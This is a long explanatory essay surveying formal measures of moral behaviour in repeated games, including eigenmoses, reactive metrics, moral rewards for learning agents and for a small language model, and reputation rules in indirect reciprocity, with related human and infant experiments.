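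The new definition is also much harder to turn into numbers. As one reader noted, instead of a single matrix we would need one for every player at every moment, to represent what that player knew at the time about how everyone had treated everyone else. It is not obvious that these matrices lead to one overall set of scores. And when two strangers meet, either could excuse almost anything by claiming to have suspected the other from the start. The reader suggested requiring players to presume others moral until they have evidence to the contrary, but wasn't sure that this would be enough.

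Ilya Shpitser, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that adding time would solve the problem. He thought that a record of moves in a prisoner's dilemma is such a simple language that very different moral stories will always share the same description. For example, we can record that Dan stopped cleaning first, but we can't tell whether he was to blame without knowing that he had glandular fever.

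Singer-Clark replied to readers who disliked the idea of a formula for morality. He said that when an explicit formula gives a terrible answer, we can trace the mathematics back to the step that caused it, and then change either the formula or our minds. The discussion of his metrics partly supports him. Within two days of the essay's appearance, readers had traced the problem with the crime syndicate to the missing order of events, which would have been harder with a vague remark about being good to good people. But Shpitser objected that some of the missing information was never in the moves, so changing the formula can't supply it.

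Readers also wanted the score to account for a single heroic act, a wrongdoer's change of heart and the misbehaviour of small children. One reader remarked that applying eigenmoses to toddlers would mean treating them in ways that most people would reject. Someone would have to identify which players are children, and so make a moral judgement about them, before computing the scores. Aaronson listed atonement and heroism among the open problems.

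### The company a player keeps

Molnar and colleagues consider the most serious objection to be that a player's score depends on who else is playing. In the library's example, always cooperate gets 0.37 on eigenmoses and tit-for-tat gets 0.60. If we remove always defect from the tournament, the three remaining players cooperate with one another in every round and get 0.58 each. With four defectors, always cooperate gets 0.20 and tit-for-tat gets 0.64. Always cooperate makes the same move in every round of all three tournaments, but its eigenmoses score is the total of everyone's scores divided by the eigenvalue, so it depends only on what the other players are like.

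It isn't entirely a fault that a player's score depends on the other players. A man who lends his car to anyone who asks does no harm in a village of honest people, but may do a lot of harm in a village of bank robbers. If we judge people partly by what their kindness leads to, our judgement should depend on the company they keep. But it should then also depend on whether the man knew about the robberies, which the metrics don't measure. We also can't compare scores from different tournaments. A player who is kind to everyone might score 0.37 in one tournament, and a rather unpleasant player might get the same score in another.

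AdamT suggested going further and scoring a player by its effect on how much everyone cooperates. Singer-Clark proposed running the tournament once with the player and once without it, then comparing the overall rates of cooperation, either including the player's own moves or leaving them out. Aaronson objected that a terrorist might frighten millions of people into being kinder to their families. Singer-Clark thought the terrorist's own acts would normally outweigh this if we counted them. Aaronson would not approve of the terrorist even if they didn't outweigh it, because he thought a society could not function if it allowed murder for the greater good. This problem hardly arises in an ordinary IPD tournament, since each match is separate and a player can affect only its own partners.

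Molnar and colleagues instead looked for scores that don't depend on which players entered. They also doubted that Singer-Clark's method could handle games in which neither move is clearly the kind one. Every metric in this section starts from a count of cooperation, so someone has to decide what counts as cooperating before the matrix can be built.

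## Scoring a strategy against all opponents, and scoring single moves

A player's eigenmoses score can change when another player enters the tournament. To avoid this, Molnar and colleagues average how a strategy would behave against every possible reactive opponent, and call the result its reactive mean. Other researchers score each move separately and use the scores as rewards for artificial players that learn by trial and error.

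### From two probabilities to long-run behaviour

Suppose Ruth cleans with probability 0.8 if Dan cleaned the week before, and with probability 0.3 if he didn't. Dan's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. We can use these four numbers to work out how often each of them will clean in the long run.

As before, we can call a player's two probabilities *p* and *q*. Let *r* be the difference *p* − *q*. Ruth's *r* is 0.5 and Dan's is 0.4. If Ruth cleans in a share *c* of weeks and Dan in a share *c*′, then *c* = 0.3 + 0.5*c*′, because she cleans 30% of the time anyway and his cleaning raises this by up to 50 percentage points. For the same reason, *c*′ = 0.2 + 0.4*c*. The general solution of two such equations, with a prime for the opponent's numbers, is

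*c* = (*q* + *rq*′)/(1 − *rr*′).

So Ruth cleans in (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 50%, of weeks and Dan in 40%. It makes no difference how they began, since the effect of the first week fades. (Two tit-for-tat players are an exception. They copy each other perfectly, so the effect of their first moves never fades, and the formula would require dividing by zero.)

### Four ideas of justice

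Molnar and colleagues give a formula for each of four loose ideas of what makes a player just. The last column applies the formulas to Ruth's behaviour towards Dan.

| Metric | A player is just if they... | Formula | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niceness | treat kind players well | *p*(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *pp*′) | 0.62 |
| Cooperation rate | treat other players well | (*q* + *rq*′)/(1 − *rr*′) | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | treat others well when others treat them well | *p* − *q* | 0.50 |
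| Reciprocity | treat others as others treat them | *pc*′ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*′) | 0.74 |

Niceness is the probability that, after a round in which both players cooperated, the other player is the first to defect. Suppose that after a week in which both cleaned, Ruth cleans again with probability 0.8 and Dan with probability 0.6. They both clean again with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so their cooperation ends with probability 0.52. Dan alone ends it with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so Ruth's niceness is 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62. If they both stop in the same week, it counts against both of them.

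Reciprocity is the share of rounds in which a player's move matches the other player's previous move. Dan cleans in 40% of weeks, and Ruth cleans the week after 80% of the time. In the 60% of weeks when he doesn't clean, she skips cleaning the week after 70% of the time. Her reciprocity is therefore (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74.

The formula for responsiveness doesn't fit the idea behind it very well. Someone who always cooperates is good to everyone who is good to them, but gets a responsiveness of 0 because they are good to everyone else too. The probability *p* alone would fit better. Molnar and colleagues suggest a measure like this as a possible extension.

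### Tit-for-tat and the Bully

To show what reciprocity adds, Molnar and colleagues describe a strategy they call the Bully. It defects on the first move, then defects against players who have just cooperated and cooperates with players who have just defected. It is the exact opposite of tit-for-tat. Here are the first four rounds of a match between the two strategies, with Axelrod's payoffs.

| Round | Tit-for-tat plays | The Bully plays | Points to tit-for-tat | Points to the Bully |
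|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each player cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 points per round, so we can't tell them apart by how often they cooperate or how many points they score. Singer-Clark's cooperation matrix would have 0.5 in both entries for this match.

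The next table gives the scores of several strategies against an opponent who decides every move by tossing a coin. This opponent's *p*′ and *q*′ are both 1/2, so niceness simplifies to *p*/(2 − *p*), the cooperation rate to the average of *p* and *q*, and reciprocity to (1 + *r*)/2.

| Strategy | Niceness | Cooperation rate | Responsiveness | Reciprocity | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
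| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*q* = 0.1) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.175 |
| The Bully | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 2.25 |

Tit-for-tat gets the highest possible reciprocity score and the Bully the lowest. Molnar and colleagues think this is right, because the Bully's habit of "preying on the kind, and capitulating to the cruel" seems evil to them. They report no ratings by other people. Some of the other scores are harder to accept. Always cooperate and always defect both get 0.5 for reciprocity, because each matches half of the coin-tosser's moves. Always defect also scores above the Bully, even though the Bully cooperates half the time. It isn't obvious that someone who is cruel to everybody is better than someone who is cruel only to kind people.

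These metrics handle mistakes better than Singer-Clark's, which give two tit-for-tat players much lower scores if they make mistakes. A tit-for-tat player who errs on 1% of moves is still a reactive player and matches the other player's last move 99% of the time, so its reciprocity hardly changes.

The four metrics still don't fully capture the order of events. Niceness reflects who breaks off cooperation, but all four leave out the opening move. A player who defects on the first move and then copies the other player has the same *p* and *q* as tit-for-tat, and so gets the same four scores, even if that first defection caused all the later ones.

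An observer also needs to know both *p* and *q*, and if Dan cleans every week, we learn nothing about Ruth's *q*.

### Averaging over every opponent

A strategy's reactive mean is its average score over all opponents, with every combination of *p*′ and *q*′ between 0 and 1 equally likely. For always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and the Bully, the four moral scores are exactly the same as in the table for the coin-tosser, but the points differ slightly. By the paper's formulas, the Bully averages slightly more points than tit-for-tat, about 2.31 against 2.19.

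Molnar and colleagues then calculated how each metric correlates with points across all reactive strategies, in both the IPD and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a blocked road. Each would rather the other dug, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. A correlation of −1 would mean that points fall in a straight line as the moral score rises.

| Metric | Correlation with points in the IPD | Correlation with points in the snowdrift game |
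|---|---|---|
| Niceness | −0.72 | −0.88 |
| Cooperation rate | −0.99 | −0.81 |
| Responsiveness | −0.07 | −0.51 |
| Reciprocity | −0.07 | −0.51 |

They describe responsiveness and reciprocity as only weakly related to success. This is true in the IPD, but −0.51 is not a weak correlation. The two metrics also correlate almost perfectly with each other, so reporting both adds little. Niceness is nearly redundant too, since its correlation with *p* is 0.98.

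Molnar and colleagues suggest that a player could be almost perfectly just, in the sense of treating others as they treat the player, and still beat about half of all reactive opponents. In the long run, a tit-for-tat player cooperates exactly as often as each opponent does, and so ties with all of them. Someone who plays almost like tit-for-tat will therefore usually win or lose by a small margin.

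The correlations in the table depend on the opponents, and most opponents chosen in this way do little to reward cooperation, so we can't conclude that kindness doesn't help a player score in general. Wolfe and Plotkin show that in a donation game, a player gains by cooperating more often only if the other player's *r* is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If helping gives the other player twice what it costs, *r* must be above 1/2, and only one in eight opponents meets this condition when all values of *p*′ and *q*′ are equally likely. If every opponent met it, the correlation between cooperation and points would be positive.

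Nobody has shown that real opponents are spread evenly over all reactive strategies, and if they were, learning from experience would probably change that. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated learners started out evenly spread but soon became unevenly spread.

The choice of opponents can change the moral rankings too. Always cooperate and always defect tie on reciprocity only because the opponents cooperate half the time on average. Among opponents who cooperate 20% of the time whatever anyone does, always defect matches 80% of their moves and always cooperate matches only 20%, so a player who never helps anyone scores much higher on reciprocity. Among opponents who cooperate 80% of the time, the scores are reversed.

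Molnar and colleagues score every player against the same fixed population of opponents, which makes the scores comparable. They call the measures objective because a player's scores don't vary with the population, but a different fixed population would have given different scores. They accept that other distributions of opponents are possible and suggest trying some. Responsiveness is the only score that doesn't depend on the choice of population, since *p* − *q* is the same whoever the opponent is.

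### Scoring one move at a time

We can also score each move as it happens and add up the results. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) defines several such scores and uses them to train agents. The agents here are simple computer programs that try out moves and come to prefer those that bring higher rewards. An ordinary agent's reward is its payoff in the game, but a "moral" agent gets one of these scores instead.

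| Score | Reward for a move | Moral view behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Duty: follow the norm of not betraying cooperators |
| Sum | The agent's payoff plus the other player's | Utilitarianism: maximise everyone's total welfare |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum | The virtue of fairness |
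| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | The virtue of kindness |

They also tried a mixture that gave equal weight to equality and kindness. They acknowledge that all these rewards greatly simplify the moral theories.

We can compare these scores with the reactive metrics by applying them to four of the strategies above. The next table gives the average reward per round against the coin-tosser, with Axelrod's payoffs.

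| Strategy | Norm penalty | Sum | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always defect | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The Bully | −2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Only the norm penalty distinguishes tit-for-tat from the Bully, because only that score depends on what the other player did before. It doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from always cooperate, since the norm doesn't cover how to treat defectors. Equality doesn't distinguish any of the four strategies. Payoffs are equal when both players cooperate and also when both defect, so flatmates who never clean get the full equality score.

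Cooperating raises the sum whatever the other player does, because it gives the other player more points than the cooperator loses. An agent that wants to maximise the sum should therefore cooperate even with a player who always exploits it, at least if that player will never change.

### What the agents learned

In the 2023 study, each agent saw what both players had done in the last round. It kept an estimate of the reward each move would bring, both immediately and later. At first it chose at random, and over 10,000 rounds it came to pick whichever move had the higher estimate. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing of agents 100 times in each of three games, with slightly different payoffs from Axelrod's.

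In the IPD, the selfish agent, trained on its own payoffs, learned to defect against everyone. Agents trained on the norm penalty, the sum, kindness or the mixture always cooperated, both with one another and with the selfish agent, which exploited them.

The norm-followers let the selfish agent exploit them, which is surprising because after the other player defects, a norm-follower gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects. They may keep cooperating because of some detail of the learning procedure, such as which move the program picks when two estimates are equal. So we can't assume that an agent's behaviour reflects the moral view behind its reward.

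Agents trained on equality did worse. Pairs of them ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs, and they exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. They even achieved less equality than the other moral agents. Tennant and colleagues found that this was partly because the training was too short, as the equality agents slowly became cooperative when trained for much longer.

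The selfish agent cooperated more in the other two games. In the volunteer's dilemma, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game, it reached mutual cooperation with another selfish agent in 21% of runs and with most of the moral agents in over 40%. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, it reached mutual cooperation with most moral agents in over 55% of runs. Its reward was always its own payoff, so it cooperated more because the game was different, not because its motives had improved. It would still get a higher score if only its moves were scored.

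In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put similar agents into populations of 16 and let them choose their partners. Each agent could see every other agent's last move. The populations also included malicious agents, whose rewards reversed the moral ones. For example, they could be rewarded for defecting or for lowering the total payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and eight others that were each of a different type.

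When most agents were trained on the sum or on kindness, about 70% of players were cooperating by the end, compared with about 60% when most were norm-followers. The norm-followers cooperated nearly all the time, but they preferred partners who had just defected. They were penalized for betraying a cooperator, so the safest way to avoid the penalty was to avoid playing with cooperators. The malicious agents exploited them repeatedly, and the norm-followers earned fewer points in the game than any other type.

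A person who behaved like this would keep the rule perfectly but miss its purpose. Someone who never breaks a promise because he never makes one hasn't shown that he is trustworthy. The norm penalty counts only violations, so an agent that avoids cooperators gets the same penalty as one that treats them well.

The equality agents never became fully cooperative in these populations. But where they were the majority, the selfish agent unexpectedly cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with little more than 5% in most other populations. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own behaviour, since they too cooperated about 40% of the time.

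### Whether the training carries over to other games

An agent that has learned to cooperate in the IPD may have learned something general, such as caring about the total payoff, or only which move to make in that game. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. Language models work with text, so one can describe any game to them in words.

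The prompt gave the model a payoff table and each player's last move, and the model had to output "action1" or "action2". The prompt didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma or call either move cooperation. In the main experiments, the model played against tit-for-tat for 1,000 training rounds, each with a small batch of games. Tennant and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on its own payoff, the norm penalty (now 3 points), the sum of both players' payoffs, or its own payoff and the penalty together. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds.

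The copies trained on the norm penalty learned almost never to defect against a cooperator, and those trained on the sum learned to cooperate. The copies trained on payoff learned to defect, even though steady defection against tit-for-tat earned 1 point a round and steady cooperation would have earned 3. Apparently they learned to play only for the points from the next move. Some copies were trained on payoff for the first 500 rounds and on a moral reward for the rest. They partly unlearned selfish play during training, and when tested they played much like copies trained only on the moral reward.

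Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on the IPD and four other games, with the new labels "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. Each pair of payoffs in the table lists the model's first, unless only one player cooperates, in which case the cooperator's is first. The last two columns give the players' average combined payoff if the model always cooperates or always defects, assuming the opponent is equally likely to make either move.

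| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 |

The models trained on the norm penalty almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated, in any of the five games. They mostly defected against players who had just defected. The models trained on the sum cooperated almost all the time in every game. In the first four games, always cooperating does as well as any fixed choice, so their success there doesn't show whether they had learned to maximise the sum. In the fifth game, a model helps both players by "defecting", but the models still cooperated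 and got about a quarter of the sum they could have had. They seem to have learned to cooperate even when that lowers the sum.

The norm-followers' success has a similar weakness. In defective coordination, the move called "cooperate" leads to the worse outcome for both players. Sticking to it because the other player chose it last time is hardly loyalty, yet any departure from it counts as a betrayal under the norm penalty.

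Other checks by Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had learned partly from labels and positions. When "action1" and "action2" swapped meanings, the models trained on payoff looked very moral and the moral ones looked worse, because both kept choosing their familiar label. When the labels were new but the rows and columns of the payoff table were both in reverse order, the models trained on payoff again looked more cooperative than the moral ones. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might respond more to what the moves do.

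Tennant and colleagues scored the models with the same formulas they had used as rewards, and they don't report asking people to rate the models' behaviour in this study or the two earlier ones. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score for following the norm without anyone checking whether people would approve of its behaviour.

They also gave the models a problem very like Ruth and Dan's. Two friends share a flat, and each can clean it or wait for the other to do it. The description explained the consequences in words, without points. The models trained on the norm penalty or the sum still leaned towards cleaning, and those trained on payoff leaned towards waiting, but they all chose more randomly than in the games with numbers.

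## Reputation rules as models of moral judgement

In models of indirect reciprocity, the players themselves call one another good or bad, whereas so far someone outside the game has done the scoring. The players' opinions of one another determine who gets help. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) sums up the idea as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours."

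Suppose the residents of Ruth and Dan's building often need help moving furniture. Each time, one randomly chosen resident (the recipient) needs help and another (the donor) could give it. The building is so large that the same two people rarely meet twice, so the donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. The donor either helps or refuses, and the payoffs are those of the donation game. Other residents then judge the donor good or bad, and use that judgement to decide whether to help when the donor later needs it.

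Each resident therefore has an assessment rule, which determines what they think of a donor, and an action rule, which determines whom they help. The usual action rule is to help good people and refuse bad ones. The table compares three well-known assessment rules.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
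| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Theorists call the last case justified defection. Image scoring depends only on what the donor did, while the other two rules also depend on the recipient's reputation. Stern judging is similar to eigenmoses, which also rewards players for refusing to cooperate with bad ones.

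### Why image scoring undermines itself

Suppose every resident starts out good, judges by image scoring and helps only good people. One day Dan forgets to help Ruth.

1. Dan refused a good person, so he becomes bad.
2. Priya refuses to help Dan because he is bad, so she becomes bad too.
3. Tom refuses to help Priya because she is now bad, and becomes bad in turn.

Priya and Tom only followed their action rule. Under simple standing or stern judging, the chain would have stopped with Dan, because Priya would have stayed good after refusing him.

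Under image scoring, a bad player can recover by helping a good one, but not fast enough to stop the share of good players from falling. Suppose everyone acts as a donor once per round, everyone hears what happened, and 1% of attempts to help fail. A donor is good after the round only if the recipient was good and the help succeeded, so the share of good players is multiplied by 0.99 each round. It halves after 69 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. Under the other two rules, a donor becomes bad only by failing to help a good recipient, and the share of good players settles at about 99%.

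Priya could protect her reputation by helping Dan anyway. But if everybody helped him, Dan would have no reason to help anyone. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this dilemma the "Achilles heel" of image scoring. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) likewise concluded that once players make errors, standing can support indirect reciprocity but image scoring cannot.

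This argument is strongest against a strict version of image scoring, in which a person's reputation depends only on their last act. Sigmund describes models in which people have a numerical score, so one refusal only slightly damages a generous person's reputation. He also reports Berger's 2011 finding that cooperation can be sustained by a tolerant version of image scoring, in which people judge someone by two past acts and overlook a single refusal.

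### How theorists found the leading eight

An observer might also consider the donor's previous reputation. The donor was good or bad, the recipient was good or bad, and the donor helped or refused, which makes eight situations. An assessment rule gives one of two verdicts in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule depends only on the two reputations, so it covers four situations, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. Pairing each assessment rule with each action rule gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.

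Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of these in work published in 2004 and 2006. They looked for combinations that would keep cooperation high if everyone used them, and that no small group could beat by adopting a different action rule. Only eight assessment rules passed, and theorists call them the "leading eight".

The eight rules agree in five of the eight situations. Helping a good recipient makes the donor good, and refusing one makes the donor bad, whatever the donor's reputation was before. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The leading eight consist of every possible combination of verdicts on the remaining three situations. Here are four of the eight, with the first on the list labelled L1.

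| What the donor does | L1 | Simple standing | Stern judging | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good donor helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| A bad donor helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| A bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Image scoring is not among the leading eight because it condemns justified defection. Sigmund finds it odd that under both simple standing and stern judging, a bad person can become good just by refusing to help another bad person. This can't happen under L1 or under Staying, a rule that leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed Staying in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* as a way of abstaining from judgement.

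The search suggests one reason to tolerate justified defection, that people need to be able to refuse help to free riders without being taken for free riders. But it assumes that everyone already uses the same assessment rule and agrees about who is good. Sigmund points out that the leading eight are stable against other ways of acting but not against other ways of judging, so the search can't explain how a population came to judge by one of these rules.

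In *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), different assessment rules competed. The simulations had 64 tribes of 64 people, and everyone in a tribe judged by the same rule. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's rule then shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging won under several models of conflict. Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to its "never being morally dubious", because in every encounter one move is good and the other is bad. That clarity depended on the convenient assumption that a single witness judged each act and the rest of the tribe adopted the verdict without error.

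### When people disagree about who is good

Stern judging does badly once people keep their own opinions. Suppose Ruth missed Dan's latest good deed and still thinks he is bad, while Priya thinks he is good. Tom now helps Dan. Under stern judging, Ruth calls Tom bad for helping a bad person, and Priya calls him good. They disagreed about one person before and now disagree about two. Under simple standing, both would call Tom good. (If Tom refused to help Dan, they would disagree about Tom under either rule.)

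Sigmund roughly estimates the size of this effect by treating different people's opinions as independent. If 1% of attempts to help fail, people end up thinking well of about 91% of others under simple standing but only 50% under stern judging. Satoshi Uchida's computer simulations gave a similar result for stern judging. Even slightly imperfect information eventually made people's opinions of one another random, so their choices about whom to help were effectively random too.

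In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) carried out a much larger search with private opinions. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a combination of rules doesn't change what anyone does, so the 4,096 combinations reduce to 2,080 distinct ones. Murase and Hilbe used a supercomputer to let all of these compete in populations of 50 players. Everyone saw every donation and judged it for themselves, with occasional mistakes. Players tended to copy those who earned more, and now and then someone tried a new combination at random.

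When all 50 players mixed freely, they cooperated less than 20% of the time on average. Players following rules like L1 could replace defectors but did not last. When nearly everyone has a good reputation, a player who helps everybody does about as well as one who follows L1, so unconditional helpers can spread by chance. Once these helpers are common, defectors exploit them and take over.

Murase and Hilbe then divided a larger population into many groups of 50. Players interacted only within their own group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied someone from outside. Almost full cooperation now evolved across a wide range of settings. A few groups of defectors always survived, which stopped unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere else. The result depended on having many groups and on letting observers consider the donor's previous reputation. Without that information,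 cooperation mostly stayed below 50%.

L1 was often the most successful rule. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good person refuses a bad one. It differs from simple standing only over a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, the verdict that Sigmund found odd. This difference matters a great deal because most refusals are of this kind in a population with many defectors. Under simple standing, many defectors count as good for refusing one another, so followers of the rule keep helping them, whereas under L1 they stay bad.

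These results don't rule out stern judging in every population. Murase and Hilbe discuss a model by Kessinger and colleagues in which gossip gives everyone in a group the same opinions and stern judging does best. They suggest finding out how people judge a good person who helps a bad one, because this help counts as good under L1 but not under stern judging.

### What people say about justified defection

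*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments run through a Japanese crowdsourcing service, each with a different 200 people. Every participant judged all four combinations of helping or refusing a good or bad recipient.

In the first experiment, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker either works hard and always covers for others, or often takes time off for selfish reasons. In the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. The person asking either gives friendly advice to others or talks about them behind their backs. In the third, the recipient in an anonymous game has given money in either all or none of their last five rounds as donor.

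Participants rated on five-point scales how reliable the donor was, how much they liked the donor and how sympathetic they felt towards the donor. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. Here are the median scores.

| What the donor does | Night shift | Personal advice | Money game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
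| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People judged helping a bad recipient nearly as favourably as helping a good one, which contradicts stern judging. Justified defection is bad under image scoring and good under simple standing, but people's median score for it was exactly neutral. The scores had a single peak, in the middle, whereas they should have had two if some people followed image scoring and others followed simple standing.

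L1 fits better because a donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps their existing reputation. The donors in these scenarios had none, so L1 predicts a neutral verdict on justified defection. Staying predicts the same, but it also wrongly predicts a neutral verdict on helping a bad recipient. Eigenmoses fits no better than stern judging, since it lowers the scores of players who are kind to bad ones.

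The meaning of the neutral scores is less clear. Yamamoto and colleagues say that participants withheld judgement, but accept that some may not have known what to think. The scoring could also give a 9 to someone with two definite opinions, who finds the refuser unreliable but sympathises with him. The money game, which is closest to the theorists' models, also gave the weakest results. The median score in that game for refusing a perfect cooperator was only one point below the median for refusing a perfect defector.

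In a larger follow-up, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) also varied the donor's reputation. They collected 1,850 responses, again in Japan, and each participant judged one of 18 scenes. The donor and the recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none, and participants treated having none as neutral. The researchers then sorted the ratings for each scene into good, neutral and bad.

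| Donor's reputation beforehand | Verdict after helping anyone | After refusing a good or neutral recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neutral | Good |
| Neutral | Good | Bad | Neutral |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Helping raises a donor one level, unless they are already at the top. Refusing lowers them one level, unless the recipient is bad, in which case their level stays the same. This rule is like L1 with a third level added, and it makes the conflict with theory much smaller than the 2020 experiments suggested. The leading eight require that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, and these participants rated such donors as good. The earlier experiments could not have shown this, because participants were not told about the donor's past.

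Participants may have rated the good donor highly only because the scenario describes her as a hard worker whom everyone likes, and not because they approved of her refusal. No participant rated the same donor before and after the act, so the changes in the table are differences between the reputation given in the story and the final rating.

Yamamoto and colleagues also simulated a population that judges in this graded way. When 2% of attempts to help failed and new action rules arose at random at a rate of 2%, agents ended up helping everyone who was good or neutral, and cooperation was nearly complete. With 5% failures and a 1% rate of new rules, agents kept helping only those who were neutral, and cooperation stayed at about a third. So even if people judge like this, their judgements alone don't guarantee cooperation.

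Another experiment gave participants two opposite verdicts on the same justified defection. Both verdicts came from humans, both came from AI systems, or one came from each. According to *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants clearly sided with one verdict only when an AI called the act good and a human called it bad. They stayed largely neutral in the other conditions, including when a human called the act good and an AI called it bad.

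### Whom people help when money is at stake

A neutral rating in a questionnaire costs nothing, so people may act on a different rule when they have to pay. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016), a review of laboratory games, describes an experiment that Milinski and Claus Wedekind published in 2000. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. A donor could give up 2 francs so that a recipient gained 4, and knew that this recipient would never be able to return the favour. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had been more generous on average than those who got none.

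That result shows indirect reciprocity, but it fits both image scoring and standing. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) describes a game designed to distinguish the two. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the researchers had secretly told to refuse every time. Refusing to help this seventh player was justified, so under standing, others should have kept helping anyone who did so, while under image scoring they should have refused.

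The other players penalised the refusers almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The refusers seem to have expected this, because they compensated by helping others more, which would have been pointless if everyone had accepted their excuse.

Milinski suggests that image scoring is easier to use when information is missing. To decide whether Priya was justified in refusing Dan, Tom must know whether Dan deserved it, which depends on whom Dan had refused and why, and so on. If Tom doesn't know about one of these earlier moves, he can be left unable to judge Priya. If he just counts how often she has helped and refused, a few missing moves hardly matter. This plausibly explains why people might have acquired the habit of image scoring, but not why the participants used it in this experiment, where they had seen every earlier move themselves.

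But Yamamoto and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people did take the recipient's reputation into account, even though they had to pay to learn it. So we can't conclude that people always ignore excuses. The ratings and the money games also measure different things. Tom may think Priya's refusal was understandable and still give his 2 francs to someone more generous. If so, a metric that matched what people say about players might not match whom they help.

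### Infants who prefer the punisher

Some of the evidence against L1 comes from infants. In *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) showed infants characters who treated others well or badly. Five-month-olds preferred characters who were kind, no matter to whom. Eight-month-olds preferred characters who were kind to helpful individuals and characters who were unkind to antisocial ones. Unlike L1, stern judging predicts the eight-month-olds' preferences.

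The team also tested 64 toddlers aged 21 months. According to Medical Xpress (2011), the toddlers took treats away from puppets that had harmed others and gave treats to helpful ones. This shows whom toddlers will punish, but not what they think of someone else who punishes. The eight-month-olds' choices are better evidence about judgement.

The infants' choices are still hard to compare with the adults' ratings. According to *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, critics questioned whether details of the procedure influenced infants' choices in an earlier study with helpful and unhelpful characters. An infant who has to pick one of two characters also can't give a neutral answer. But the results still conflict, because the adults rated people who helped a bad recipient above people who refused one, and the eight-month-olds made the opposite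 choice.

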